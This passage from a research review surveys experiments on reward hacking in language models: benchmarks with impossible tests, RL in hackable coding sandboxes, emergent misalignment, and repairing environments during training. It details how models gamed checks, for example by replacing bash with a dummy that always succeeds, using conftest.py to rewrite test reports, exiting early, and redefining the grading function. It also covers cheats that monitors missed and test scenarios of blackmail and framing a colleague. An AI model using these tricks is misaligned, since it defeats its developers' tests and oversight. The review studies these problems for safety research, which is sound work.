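Training one copy of a model with tools and another without them looks feasible for bug repair. The copy without tools would get the relevant source files in its prompt and write a patch in one go, while the other would explore the repository and edit it. If the grader accepted patches containing a `conftest.py` file, both copies could bypass the tests in the same way. To separate access-seeking from greater skill at finding files, the new tasks would need both permitted and forbidden directories, all equally easy to reach and equally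 useful. If training in the repository made the model open more of the permitted directories but no more of the forbidden ones, it would have taught competence without access-seeking.

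## Experiments in coding environments with exploitable tests

Without a direct comparison, the closest evidence comes from groups that trained models on coding tasks whose tests a model can pass without solving the problem. One group also trained models in a sandbox where tampering with the tests earned no reward. To compare the results, the groups needed a way to measure cheating without having a person judge every program.

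### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is such a measure, built from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (competition-style problems) and SWE-bench (real bug reports). A language model changed the tests so that they contradict the task. For example, one task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by $k$ and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with $k=3$, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18, but the changed test expects the function to return 3.

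In a *one-off* task, a single expected value in the tests is wrong. If a test expects 3 where the correct answer is 2, a correct program fails it. A model can pass the test by editing it, writing a special case that returns 3 for exactly those inputs, or returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A *conflicting* task keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so the function would have to return both 2 and 3 for the same inputs. A simple special case can't do that, but a program can count how often the tests have called it and change its answer the second time.

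The instructions tell the model that the description takes priority over the tests. The strictest version of the prompt also tells it to stop and report any test that contradicts the description. The share of tasks a model passes is therefore its cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

The cheating rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a looser prompt and on 1% with the strictest. Some of the cheating the benchmark detects may therefore reflect how a model resolves contradictory instructions. The strictest prompt leaves less room for confusion because it specifies what to do when a test is wrong. To avoid such contradictions, the training experiment in *Steering RL Training* uses only correct tests.

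Access to the tests also affects how much a trained model cheats. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in the SWE-bench tasks, cheating fell to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, though models could still cheat by writing special cases for them. Letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Researchers can also use the benchmark to measure how training changes models' behaviour.

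### Sixteen thousand attempts in hackable environments

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger ran ImpossibleBench before and after reinforcement learning, always with the strictest prompt. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on environments from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). There are four kinds of task:

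| Task | How a model can cheat |
|---|---|
| Synthetic programming tasks checked by shell commands | Often by changing files or programs that the tests use |
| Bug fixing in real Python projects | By changing the test settings so that the tests don't run |
| Rewriting part of a library from scratch | By calling the original library, which is installed but forbidden |
| Olympiad programming problems | By using the visible test cases, which the model can edit in half of the tasks |

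The model could make up to 32 tool calls per episode. Training lasted 50 steps, each with 40 tasks and eight attempts per task, or 16,000 attempts in all. The prompts did not mention that the tasks were hackable.

On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, averaged over three training runs. On Impossible-SWEbench, it rose only slightly, to about 19% (332 of 1,728 attempts across the three trained copies). None of these tasks had appeared in training, so the models had not simply memorised cheats for particular problems.

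Some of the cheats work only if the machine keeps the model's changes. Yudelson and Ivanov had trained a larger model, GPT-OSS 120b, on the same family of environments. Many of the synthetic tasks had tests that the model could neither overwrite nor satisfy with special cases, and Yudelson and Ivanov expected it to need a separate trick for each. Instead, it replaced `bash`, the program that runs shell commands, with a dummy that always reports success, so the tests passed regardless of what the code did.

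The library tasks also involve access-seeking. A model that wraps the forbidden library in a few lines of its own code uses a resource that the task explicitly withheld, and earns the reward without doing the work. ImpossibleBench doesn't measure access-seeking, because it lets the agent read and write the test files and forbids only certain uses of them. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing to break a rule about tests, but not that it seeks new permissions.

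### Ordinary bug fixing as a control

The rise from 3% to 38% could have two causes. The model may have learned to cheat because cheating earned reward, or practice with tools in a sandbox may have made it more willing to do whatever makes a test pass. Khursheed and colleagues tested the second possibility by training on SWE-smith, a collection of bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. The model still worked in a sandbox for 50 steps, but the trainer restored the tests and their settings before grading, so editing them could not earn reward.

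They ran this control only on two models that had first learned a set of written rules, which include never gaming a test. The *assigned-rules* model learned that the rules bind it because its developer says so, and the *value-grounded* model learned a reason for each rule. After the two kinds of training, the cheating rates on Impossible-LiveCodeBench were:

| Model | Ordinary bug fixing | Hackable environments |
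|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% (one run) | 52% (two runs) |
| Value-grounded rules | 6.4% (one run) | 13% (three runs) |
| gpt-oss-20b without the rules | – | 38% (three runs) |

After the control training, the assigned-rules model cheated on one of the 204 test tasks (0.5%), the same rate as before training, compared with 52% after training in the hackable environments. The value-grounded model cheated on about 13 tasks after the control training, somewhat more than before, and on an average of about 27 after training in the hackable environments. This second gap is too small to trust on one control run. According to the paper, repeat runs of the same training varied so much that even the difference between the two models in the right-hand column, 52% and 13%, could be due to chance.

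On Impossible-SWEbench, both models cheated less after the control than before it. This may be because editing a test in SWE-smith uses up a turn and gains nothing, but the experiment doesn't establish why the rate fell.

Access to a sandbox and its test files therefore did not teach much cheating by itself, as the analysis of incentives predicts when the trainer restores the tests. It did so in at least one of the two models when the checker also rewarded tampering.

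However, the control differs from the hackable set in its tasks as well as its checkers. SWE-smith contains only bug-fixing tasks, while the hackable set also includes olympiad problems, which are much closer to the tasks in LiveCodeBench. A model might carry its cheating over to LiveCodeBench partly because it had practised on similar problems. Training on the same four kinds of task with repaired checkers would remove this difference.

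*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment that changes only the checker, though in a simpler setting. The loophole is a `run_tests()` function that the model can redefine, the same one Wong and colleagues studied. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same problems with the loophole open and with it closed, three times each. With the loophole open, the model ended up cheating on about 79% of the evaluation problems, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem correctly but redefined the function anyway. With the loophole closed, it cheated on about 0%.

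### Cheating without the tools

Impossible-LiveCodeBench also has a minimal version in which the model has no tools. Khursheed and colleagues used it to test whether behavior learned in the sandbox carries over to written answers. Before the training in hackable environments, none of the models cheated often on it. Afterwards, both of the models with rules cheated whether or not they had tools. The paper gives the rates only in a chart.

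Much of what the models did in training is impossible in this version, since there is no shell to replace and no library to look up. They can still write special cases or return an object that equals anything. The result suggests that the models learned something broader than a few commands, perhaps a habit of targeting the tests when the task is hard. It doesn't show that a model would invent new tricks in an unfamiliar setting, because special cases and always-equal objects also worked in the training environments.

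Even the minimal version is not quite an answer-only task, because in the design by Zhong and colleagues a model can submit up to ten times and sees which tests failed. Before training, the models with rules gave usable answers on only 81–82% of the tasks, compared with at least 91% for the others, so part of their low starting rate may reflect unusable answers.

### Rules against cheating, learned in advance

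Khursheed and colleagues tested whether teaching a model good character protects it when later rewards favour the opposite. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on documents about a set of rules, then on answers that followed them, and finally used reinforcement learning in which another model scored how well each answer complied. One rule prohibits satisfying a test suite without doing the task, even when nobody would notice.

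The rules did not prevent cheating in coding tasks. Pooled over five runs, the two models with rules cheated in about 29% of their attempts at Impossible-LiveCodeBench and 15% at Impossible-SWEbench, calculated from the paper's counts of cheats. Plain gpt-oss-20b cheated in 38% and 19%. The rules may have helped a little, but the runs vary too much to tell. Even before the training, the models with rules cheated about as often as plain gpt-oss-20b on Impossible-SWEbench, so the rules had little effect on that kind of task to begin with.

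Continuing to reward models for following the rules did not reduce cheating either. In some runs, questions about the rules made up about a quarter of the text the model produced at each step, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. These models cheated on ImpossibleBench at least as much as models whose extra material was ordinary chat. The rules had more effect on text tasks outside coding. The extra questions were single-turn conversations, and Khursheed and colleagues think that multi-turn coding tasks, or more of the extra material, might work better.

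Character training may also have made some cheating harder to detect. Khursheed and colleagues gave each episode to a monitoring model set to wrongly flag 2% of honest episodes. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the weakest monitor, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, caught 86% of plain gpt-oss-20b's cheats but only 61% of cheats by the models with rules when it could not see their reasoning. Between these two rates is the roughly 78% of hacks that a trainer had to catch to remove the advantage of hacking in the earlier example with a 20% honest success rate. Two stronger monitors caught most of the cheats on this benchmark.

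On Impossible-SWEbench, all three monitors caught fewer of the rule-trained models' cheats than of the other models', but this gap disappeared on the 70 tasks where every model had cheated. The rule-trained models seem to have cheated more often on tasks where any cheat is hard to spot, rather than learned to hide their cheating.

### One submission and two checkers

A model can beat a checker without a sandbox. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how cheating passes from one agent to another, but it begins with four models trained separately. Each model received a hard competition problem with its test cases and submitted code once, without running commands or seeing errors. It could also submit extra files with its solution, and the checker placed them all in the folder where the testing tool, pytest,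 would run.

They call this the *leaky* checker, and they looked for three ways of beating it:

- The program ends the whole testing process with the exit code for success before any failure goes on record.
- The program returns an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.
- The submission includes a `conftest.py` file that changes failing results to passes.

A second, *strict* checker doesn't use pytest. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function on the same inputs and compares the outputs as text. As a result, a program that exits early returns no answer, the special object no longer matches, and nothing loads `conftest.py`. During training, only the leaky checker determined the reward. A solution earned four points for passing and up to one point for laying out the reasoning correctly. Hu and colleagues used the strict checker afterwards to test whether the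 passing solutions were correct.

A submission counted as a confirmed hack if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the leaky checker and failed the strict one. All 400 such submissions inspected by hand in later experiments were genuine hacks. The count leaves out correct programs that also contain a trick. It also leaves out programs with hard-coded answers, which can pass both checkers because both use the same inputs.

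Training ran for 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 problems. In one version, the system prompt described the three tricks and ended in one of five ways, from asking the model to hack to telling it that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. In all four models, the pass rate on the leaky checker rose while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Almost every pass was a hack, usually an early exit. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed and modestly reduced it. Similarly, when Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded prohibition halfway through training, hacking dropped for a while and then recovered.

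In the other version, the models learned about the tricks from documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt did not mention hacking. Hacking emerged in all four models again, though they differed in how:

| Model | Main trick | Hacks that the model's reasoning hid or presented as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Early exit, adopted later and less often | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | `conftest.py` | 30% |
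| Gemma-3-12B | Early exit | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Early exit | Nearly 100% |

The paper plots the hack rates over training instead of listing them, so the comparison between models is only rough. With this version of the training, the two Qwen models also passed the strict checker on some problems, but mostly by writing the expected answers into their code.

The choice of problems also favoured hacking, as in Wong and colleagues' runs on a hard set, because the models almost never solved them honestly. Easier problems might have produced much less hacking from the same models and leaky checker.

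### What a model has to know beforehand

Training a model on documents that describe a trick should make the trick more likely to appear in a rollout. Hu and colleagues could check this because they also trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning but without the documents. These copies rarely passed even the leaky checker, and copies trained on the documents without reinforcement learning rarely passed it either. In this experiment, the models needed both kinds of training to pass the checker often.

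Hu and colleagues generated the roughly 49,000 documents to convey seven facts, following a recipe from Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The documents did not recommend cheating, and several of the facts describe a specific trick, such as using `conftest.py` to alter test reports, and call it misaligned. The models apparently retained the technique and used it despite the disapproval once it earned reward. Before the coding runs, the researchers also gave the models ordinary instruction training on 50,000 conversations with any mention of the tricks removed, and this did not erase the knowledge.

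Hu and colleagues questioned a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that had learned to hack under the prompt about misaligned AIs. In multiple-choice questions, it still identified the tricks as reward hacks, so the training had not confused it about what counts as cheating. But when asked about its own use of a trick, it often described the trick as a way of *preventing* reward hacking, and did so more often than before the training.

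Other models found tricks without anyone describing them. In *Steering RL Training*, the prompt mentions only that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, about one in four training steps of 256 answers would include an attempt. That was evidently enough for cheating to become dominant in every run after about 80 to 100 steps. In the evaluation, the researchers picked the function's name at random from ten similar ones, and the model still cheated by redefining it, so the trick didn't depend on one specific name.

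Yudelson and Ivanov likewise told their models nothing about the flaws, though they did help exploration by changing the mix of tasks during training. GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both began to cheat fairly easily. Yudelson and Ivanov also mention reports that Anthropic had great difficulty getting its Claude models to find hacks without documents or prompts.

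A trick's difficulty probably explains some of these differences. Redefining a function named in the prompt takes one line, while altering pytest's reports requires knowing how pytest works internally. The models also differ. Kimi K2.5 never found a hack in the tasks based on real Python projects, where GPT-OSS 120b learned to change the test settings. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, found that GPT-OSS models exploited flaws in about 25% of cases without being asked to look for hacks, compared with under 5% for Qwen models. EleutherAI suspects the difference is related to how slowly Qwen learned to hack in the group's reinforcement learning environments.

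Developers therefore can't count on a model not knowing about a flaw. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about testing tools, and a model can exploit a simple enough flaw without prior knowledge. Prior knowledge seems to matter most for elaborate tricks on hard problems, where a model without it may go through a whole training run with no successes to learn from.

### Comparing the designs

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result:

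| | How the model works | Source of the flaw | What the model knows of it | Parameters | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khursheed and colleagues | Up to 32 tool calls | Environments built or altered to be hackable | Nothing specific; two models had learned a rule against gaming tests | 20 billion | Three per model, one of them discarded |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Many steps with tools | The same family of environments | Nothing | 120 billion, and the larger Kimi K2.5 | Apparently one main run per model |
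| Hu and colleagues | One submission | The usual testing tool, which loads submitted files | The tricks, from the prompt or from documents | 7 to 14 billion | Apparently one per model and condition |
| *Steering RL Training* | One submission | The solution can redefine the grading function | The function's name | 4 billion | Three per condition |

The cheating rates in different rows can't be compared. The 79% in *Steering RL Training* comes from problems with the same loophole as in training. The 38% for gpt-oss-20b comes from new tasks with contradictory tests and an instruction to stop and report them, which is a much harder test of whether cheating carries over. The higher rate for the model that submits only once therefore doesn't mean that answer-only training teaches more cheating.

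Together, though, the experiments cover two cases that the usual comparison between answers and environments leaves out. Hu and colleagues and *Steering RL Training* limited the model to one submission but let it exploit the checker, and cheating became common. The SWE-smith control allowed the model many actions but protected the checker, and cheating stayed rare or rose only slightly. Both results suggest that whether the model can exploit the checker matters more than how many actions it can take.

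The environment still matters. GPT-OSS 120b could replace `bash` only because the replacement would persist on its machine until the tests ran. A model that can explore has more ways to reach the checker, so designers have more to protect. It can also see when an attempt fails and try again, so it may find a successful trick earlier in training.

We still don't know how much this adds, because the evidence comes from different models with different flaws. The case for the checker also relies on SWE-smith runs that nobody has repeated. Running the same control three times on plain gpt-oss-20b would strengthen that case with little effort.

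## Experiments on whether learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to disable a test may have learned a trick that works only on tests, or it may have become more likely to cheat in other ways, deceive people, or seek access it wasn't given. The broadest kind of spread is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated settings. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) traces the idea to a 2025 study that fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

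That model imitated examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model repeats whatever earned reward in its own attempts, so the effect might differ. An early study of this question, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), trained a model on a curriculum of gameable environments and then tested whether it would edit the code that computes its reward. Anthropic made a larger claim in 2025. As Golechha and colleagues summarise it, models that learned to hack the company's production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment directly, because they had neither Claude's weights nor the environments.

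The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says recent evidence suggests that reward hacking is "highly generalizable". Experiments on open models support this only for some kinds of spread and some models.

### Three tricks and four open models

In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with the open-weight models OLMo-3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were coding competition problems from CodeContests, in a sandbox with the three loopholes that Hu and colleagues later borrowed: the early exit, the object that equals everything, and the `conftest.py` file. Golechha's team removed easy problems until Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the rest, which made hacking more consistent.

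The models learned about the tricks in one of two ways. In the *prompted* version, the system prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. In the *document-trained* version, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described the tricks. It then went through ordinary instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning with no mention of hacking in the prompt. As a control, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

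All four models learned to hack in the prompted version, under most of the training settings. In the document-trained version, both OLMo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. (The hack rates appear only as curves.)

To look for wider misconduct, Golechha and colleagues started from the six tests in the Anthropic study and dropped two. One had counted a model as misaligned for replying that it has no goals. The other required the model to decipher a coded message, which most open models couldn't do. Two of the remaining four ask questions, some taken from the insecure-code study and some about the model's own alignment. The other two are scenarios, which Jose and Stastny describe in their own adapted versions:

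- **Monitor disruption.** The model learns that its company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment. It also has information it could use to blackmail someone and stop the installation.
- **Framing a colleague.** The model is a trading assistant. The board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager turns out to have broken securities rules, and the model has the opportunity to invent a violation.

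The share of misaligned responses was:

| Run | Insecure-code study's questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, OLMo 7B, no drift penalty | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompted, OLMo 7B, drift penalty | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2% | 18% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
| Prompted, OLMo 32B | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| Documents, OLMo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
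| Documents, OLMo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Documents, OLMo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents, OLMo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

The drift penalty, usually called a KL penalty, lowers the reward as the model's outputs move away from the starting model's. The prompted rows show the runs with the worst misconduct, while the document rows include every run that learned to hack.

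Most of the misconduct is in the two scenarios. Even there, the rates vary widely between runs of the same recipe: OLMo 7B's rate of framing a colleague ranged from 39% to 65%. The differences from the controls, which the researchers report only in charts, are also less striking than the raw rates. Document-trained OLMo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence is weaker for OLMo 7B, because its control also became more misaligned, without any hacking.

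The first two rows also raise doubt about whether learning to hack caused the framing. In a reply to a commenter, the researchers say that prompted OLMo 7B did not learn to hack without the drift penalty. That run still framed the colleague as often as the run with the penalty. If the reply is right, hacking can't explain the 18% in the row without the penalty. But the reply may be a mistake, because an appendix describes similar hacking rates for what seem to be the same two runs.

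The overall scores are also too low. Golechha and colleagues report 12.8% for the first document-trained run, which is the sum of its four rates divided by six, so the two dropped tests seem to count as zeros. Dividing by four would give 19%. Every run in the table has the same problem, so the ranking doesn't change.

The documents describing the tricks made OLMo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B significantly more misaligned even before any reinforcement learning, although GPT-OSS 120B never went on to learn hacking from them. According to the replication, the Anthropic study found no such effect. In runs that accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, all four models learned to hack. Three became more misaligned, while GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned. In one of these runs, OLMo 7B framed the colleague 71% of the time.

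For comparison, they fine-tuned OLMo 32B on insecure code, as in the original study of emergent misalignment, and its overall score rose by about 4 points. The same model's hacking runs in the table scored around 6%, which includes any misconduct the model showed before those runs. Hacking thus seems to have had about as large an effect on this model as insecure code did, and both effects are small.

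### Documents that present hacking as acceptable

Jose and Stastny got a clearer effect from a simpler environment. They took 103 problems from LiveCodeBench and altered the tests as ImpossibleBench does, so that a correct program fails. The prompt hinted at ways to pass, such as exiting before the tests run or returning the expected outputs for the test inputs. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for one pass through the problems, which took 24 updates. By the end, the runs that learned to hack did so almost every time.

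Each run's misalignment score averages ten parts. Two are the scenarios about the monitor and the colleague. The other eight come from Petri, an automated auditor that places the model in a series of scenarios and has another model grade its conduct. The score rose as hacking increased sharply, but not in runs that never learned to hack. It also stayed low for models trained in a patched version of the environment. However, the patched version is a good control only if an honest program can pass its tests. If the tests were wrong and there were no loopholes, every attempt would score zero and the model would hardly train.

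Changing the prompt made a large difference. In some runs, the prompt also said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Those models also hacked, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. What spreads therefore seems to depend partly on what the model takes the hacking to mean. Golechha and colleagues could not confirm this when they tried similar prompts on OLMo 7B. The inoculated runs showed the most misconduct in the two scenarios, though the rates were low and uncertain.

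A prompt helps only a developer who controls the later training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn the harmless interpretation of reward hacking beforehand, from about 56,000 synthetic documents that present it as a way for developers to find and patch flaws. The documents worked by every direct measure. The model spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view in debates, and judged its own hacks more favourably than the original model did.

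After learning to hack, however, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents or inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008, the lowest value possible when comparing four runs with five). Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had raised the score on monitor disruption. Without that test, the result is only slightly weaker (p = 0.016).

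Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and misalignment that the model already had from pretraining. To check that documents can affect what spreads from learned hacking at all, they wrote about 19,000 more, claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions. A model trained on these and then taught to hack became more consequentialist, while neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. So documents could create a new association but not undo an old one, at least in one model at this scale. Far more documents, or ones about the specific tricks, might work better.

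The experiment also shows that a model's stated opinions reveal little here. The model whose answers most approved of reward hacking, and described it as compatible with being aligned, behaved worst.

### Models that find the tricks themselves

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents, the hints and the drift penalty, but the cheating that GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 learned still spread to new tasks. The trained models attempted hacks much more often than the originals and succeeded more often. The new tasks included School of Reward Hacks, where each prompt reveals a scoring method that the model can exploit, such as counting the grateful phrases in a thank-you note, and a chess environment in which the model can cheat against a strong engine.

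But the cheating spread unevenly. In a maze task, the function that computed the reward was in a file the model could have found. It seldom looked, but when it did, it gamed the function successfully. In other tasks, it often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the model learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, because a general drive for reward should have raised hacking fairly evenly wherever there was a score to game. A slight length penalty during training may also have discouraged the models from exploring, so the maze result doesn't show what they would do with more time.

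A model can know how to cheat in a new way without being inclined to do it. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35%. Qwen hacked much less often than GPT-OSS when not asked to, so that difference reflects inclination more than ability.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no sign that the cheating had spread beyond hacking. Scores on all six of the tests from the Anthropic study were close to zero. Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitor scenario, but it had done so before training too. Tests with Petri showed no significant differences between GPT-OSS 120B before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also introduced a strongly worded ban on hacking partway through one run. The ban made no difference to these tests, though it might have made matters worse, since a model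 that kept hacking would then have to keep disobeying. The models never mentioned the ban.

The smaller GPT-OSS 20B in *It's Just a Small Weapon* also learned to cheat, but egregious emergent misalignment stayed near zero. Harmful actions in simulated workplaces became slightly more common. The assigned-rules model also lied more on an honesty test, but the SWE-smith control training increased lying too, so the increase may have little to do with cheating.

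### Why the results differ

Golechha and colleagues and Yudelson and Ivanov both trained only one model in common, GPT-OSS 120B, and their results for it nearly agree. Its alignment changed very little in the replication, after it learned to hack from the prompt, and did not change measurably in the RL-only study. This leaves unexplained why OLMo-3 and Llama 3.3 became more misaligned when GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 did not.

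**Model family** may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to behave well, while the OLMo models had been through only part of the usual training. Completed training can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is also a finished chat model. GPT-OSS and Kimi aren't immune either, because Yudelson and Ivanov made both broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model needs a firm sense of itself before bad behavior can turn it into a bad model, and that many open models lack one. They propose testing this by giving models character training first. Khursheed and colleagues did something close to that with GPT-OSS 20B, and egregious misalignment still did not appear.

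**Model size** explains less. The larger OLMo model was more misaligned than the smaller one in the prompted version but less misaligned in the document-trained version. Kimi K2.5, the largest model, showed no effect.

In some cases, planted documents raised misalignment before any hacking took place. Their effects are hard to predict, because Anthropic found that documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack without demonstrating it can make hacking more or less common. Misconduct can also spread without planted documents, since Llama 3.3 became misaligned with only hints in its prompt.

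Both the documents and the hints tell the model about the tricks before it uses them. Yudelson and Ivanov think that documents may lead a model to see reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. A model that discovers the tricks by itself may never connect them in this way. This explanation would fit most of the results, including the effect of inoculation prompts on Llama 3.3. But GPT-OSS 120B was given hints in the replication and still barely changed.

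The environments also differ in how many ways a model can cheat, and the two groups expect opposite effects from this. Golechha and colleagues offered three tricks that work on every problem, so a model could memorise them. They think a wider range of flaws might force the model to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which would make it more misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range and found less misalignment. They suggest that a model with a few tricks may come to see itself as a cheater, while a model with many just learns a set of techniques. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and that it is hard to distinguish from the effect of too little training. Their result is only weak evidence against Golechha and colleagues' prediction, because the two groups used different models.

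**The evaluations** make all these comparisons less certain. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges often mistook confused or garbled answers for misalignment, and replaced them with a stricter one. Two studies can therefore use a test of the same name but count different answers as misaligned. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. One hacking version of OLMo 32B misbehaved less when told in its prompt that it was being evaluated, and this worked better than telling it to act ethically, though the samples were small. Low scores on such tests are still limited reassurance. Anthropic describes a similar problem on a larger scale, writing that its audits before release did not reveal the severity of the misalignment behind its 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

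Model family and prior knowledge of the tricks are the two best explanations, but the existing runs can't separate them. OLMo-3 and Llama 3.3 were always given documents or hints, and the models that found the tricks on their own were all GPT-OSS or Kimi. Training Llama 3.3 without hints in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments would help distinguish the two explanations. If it became misaligned there, model family would be the more likely cause.

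### Spread to access-seeking

Few of these tests measure access-seeking. The closest is a task that Yudelson and Ivanov kept out of training, in which a model can speed up a parallel computation by acquiring more processors than it should have. Hacking on this task rose steadily during training, but the model mostly cheated with resources it already had, by doing the long calculations before the timing started and reusing the results during the timed run.

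In the maze, the model could find the reward file only by searching for information that the task had not offered, and it rarely searched. Its training had made it much more inclined to use a flaw it could see than to look for one.

The scenario about framing a colleague tests the question differently, because doing so would give the AI trading programme a bigger role. OLMo 7B's high rates could mean that the model was seeking influence, that it was following the apparent logic of the story, or that it had become more likely to harm people for any benefit at all. A second version of the scenario, in which framing the colleague would bring the programme nothing, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model framed the colleague equally often in both versions, influence would not be the reason.

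For a more direct test, researchers could give a model tasks that have no permitted solution, both before and after training it in hackable environments. They could give the same tasks to a control model trained with the loopholes closed.

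## Experiments that change the environment or the training objective

If models cheat because cheating earns reward, removing that reward should stop them even if the rest of the training stays the same, but it should make less difference if they cheat out of habit. *Steering RL Training* ran one version of this test by closing a loophole before training began, and the model did not learn to cheat. A developer can also close loopholes during training, or leave them open and change how the algorithm credits actions, so that an early step gains nothing from a later payoff.

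### Repairing environments during training

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, closed loopholes during training. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems by editing Python repositories. The 256 training repositories came in eight layouts, each with its own weaknesses. In one layout the model could rewrite the tests, and in another its program could read a file of expected outputs. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on 11,000 examples, 3,000 of which contained hacks, so it did not have to discover every hack itself.

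Each training step works as follows:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, and the current version of each environment scores them.
2. A detector examines every attempt that passes. It checks whether the code changes the tests, reads data files, fakes equality or exits early. It also reruns the code in a clean sandbox without the data files.
3. The model updates on the scores as they stand, including the scores of flagged attempts.
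4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, receives the flagged code and has up to three tries at patching the environment, for example by making the tests read-only.
5. The patch takes effect from the next step if it passes three checks. The task description and the scored assertions must be intact, the hack must now fail, and known good solutions must still pass.

The system can then try a successful patch on other repositories with a similar structure.

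It may seem odd to let a detected hack keep its reward. But a penalty applies only to the hacks that a monitor flags, so it favours the ones that escape. If $\tilde r$ is the score from the tests and $M$ is 1 when the monitor flags an attempt, a model trained with a penalty earns

$$\tilde r\,(1-M)$$

The model can raise this reward by solving the task or by making a hack look innocent. With repair, it earns only $\tilde r$, which comments and explanations can't change. An honest solution that the detector flags by mistake also keeps its reward. A patch that blocked such a solution should fail the third check, because it would also block other good solutions. In two of the runs, false alarms triggered 448 repair jobs, and the checks rejected every resulting patch.

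Training reinforces the hack until the patch takes effect. After that, the hack earns zero reward and gets a negative advantage in any GRPO group with at least one honest success.

The argument against penalties covers only a single step. Over a whole run, only the hacks that the detector misses keep earning reward, so training can still favour them. Lu and colleagues reduce the problem by having the detector ignore the model's reasoning. If the detector used that reasoning, candid reasoning would lead to faster repairs, and the model would again gain by hiding its intentions.

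### Repair, penalties and masking

The study consists of 20 GRPO runs, but the main comparison has only one 160-step run per method. The table gives the average share of training attempts that passed the tests with a wrong program. It also gives results on 120 new tasks, with eight attempts at each. Pass@8 is the share of these tasks for which at least one attempt was genuinely correct.

| Method | Hacking in training | Hacking on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
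|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty; monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty; monitor reads code only | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty; same detector as repair | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Removing flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Masking flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repairing flagged environments | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
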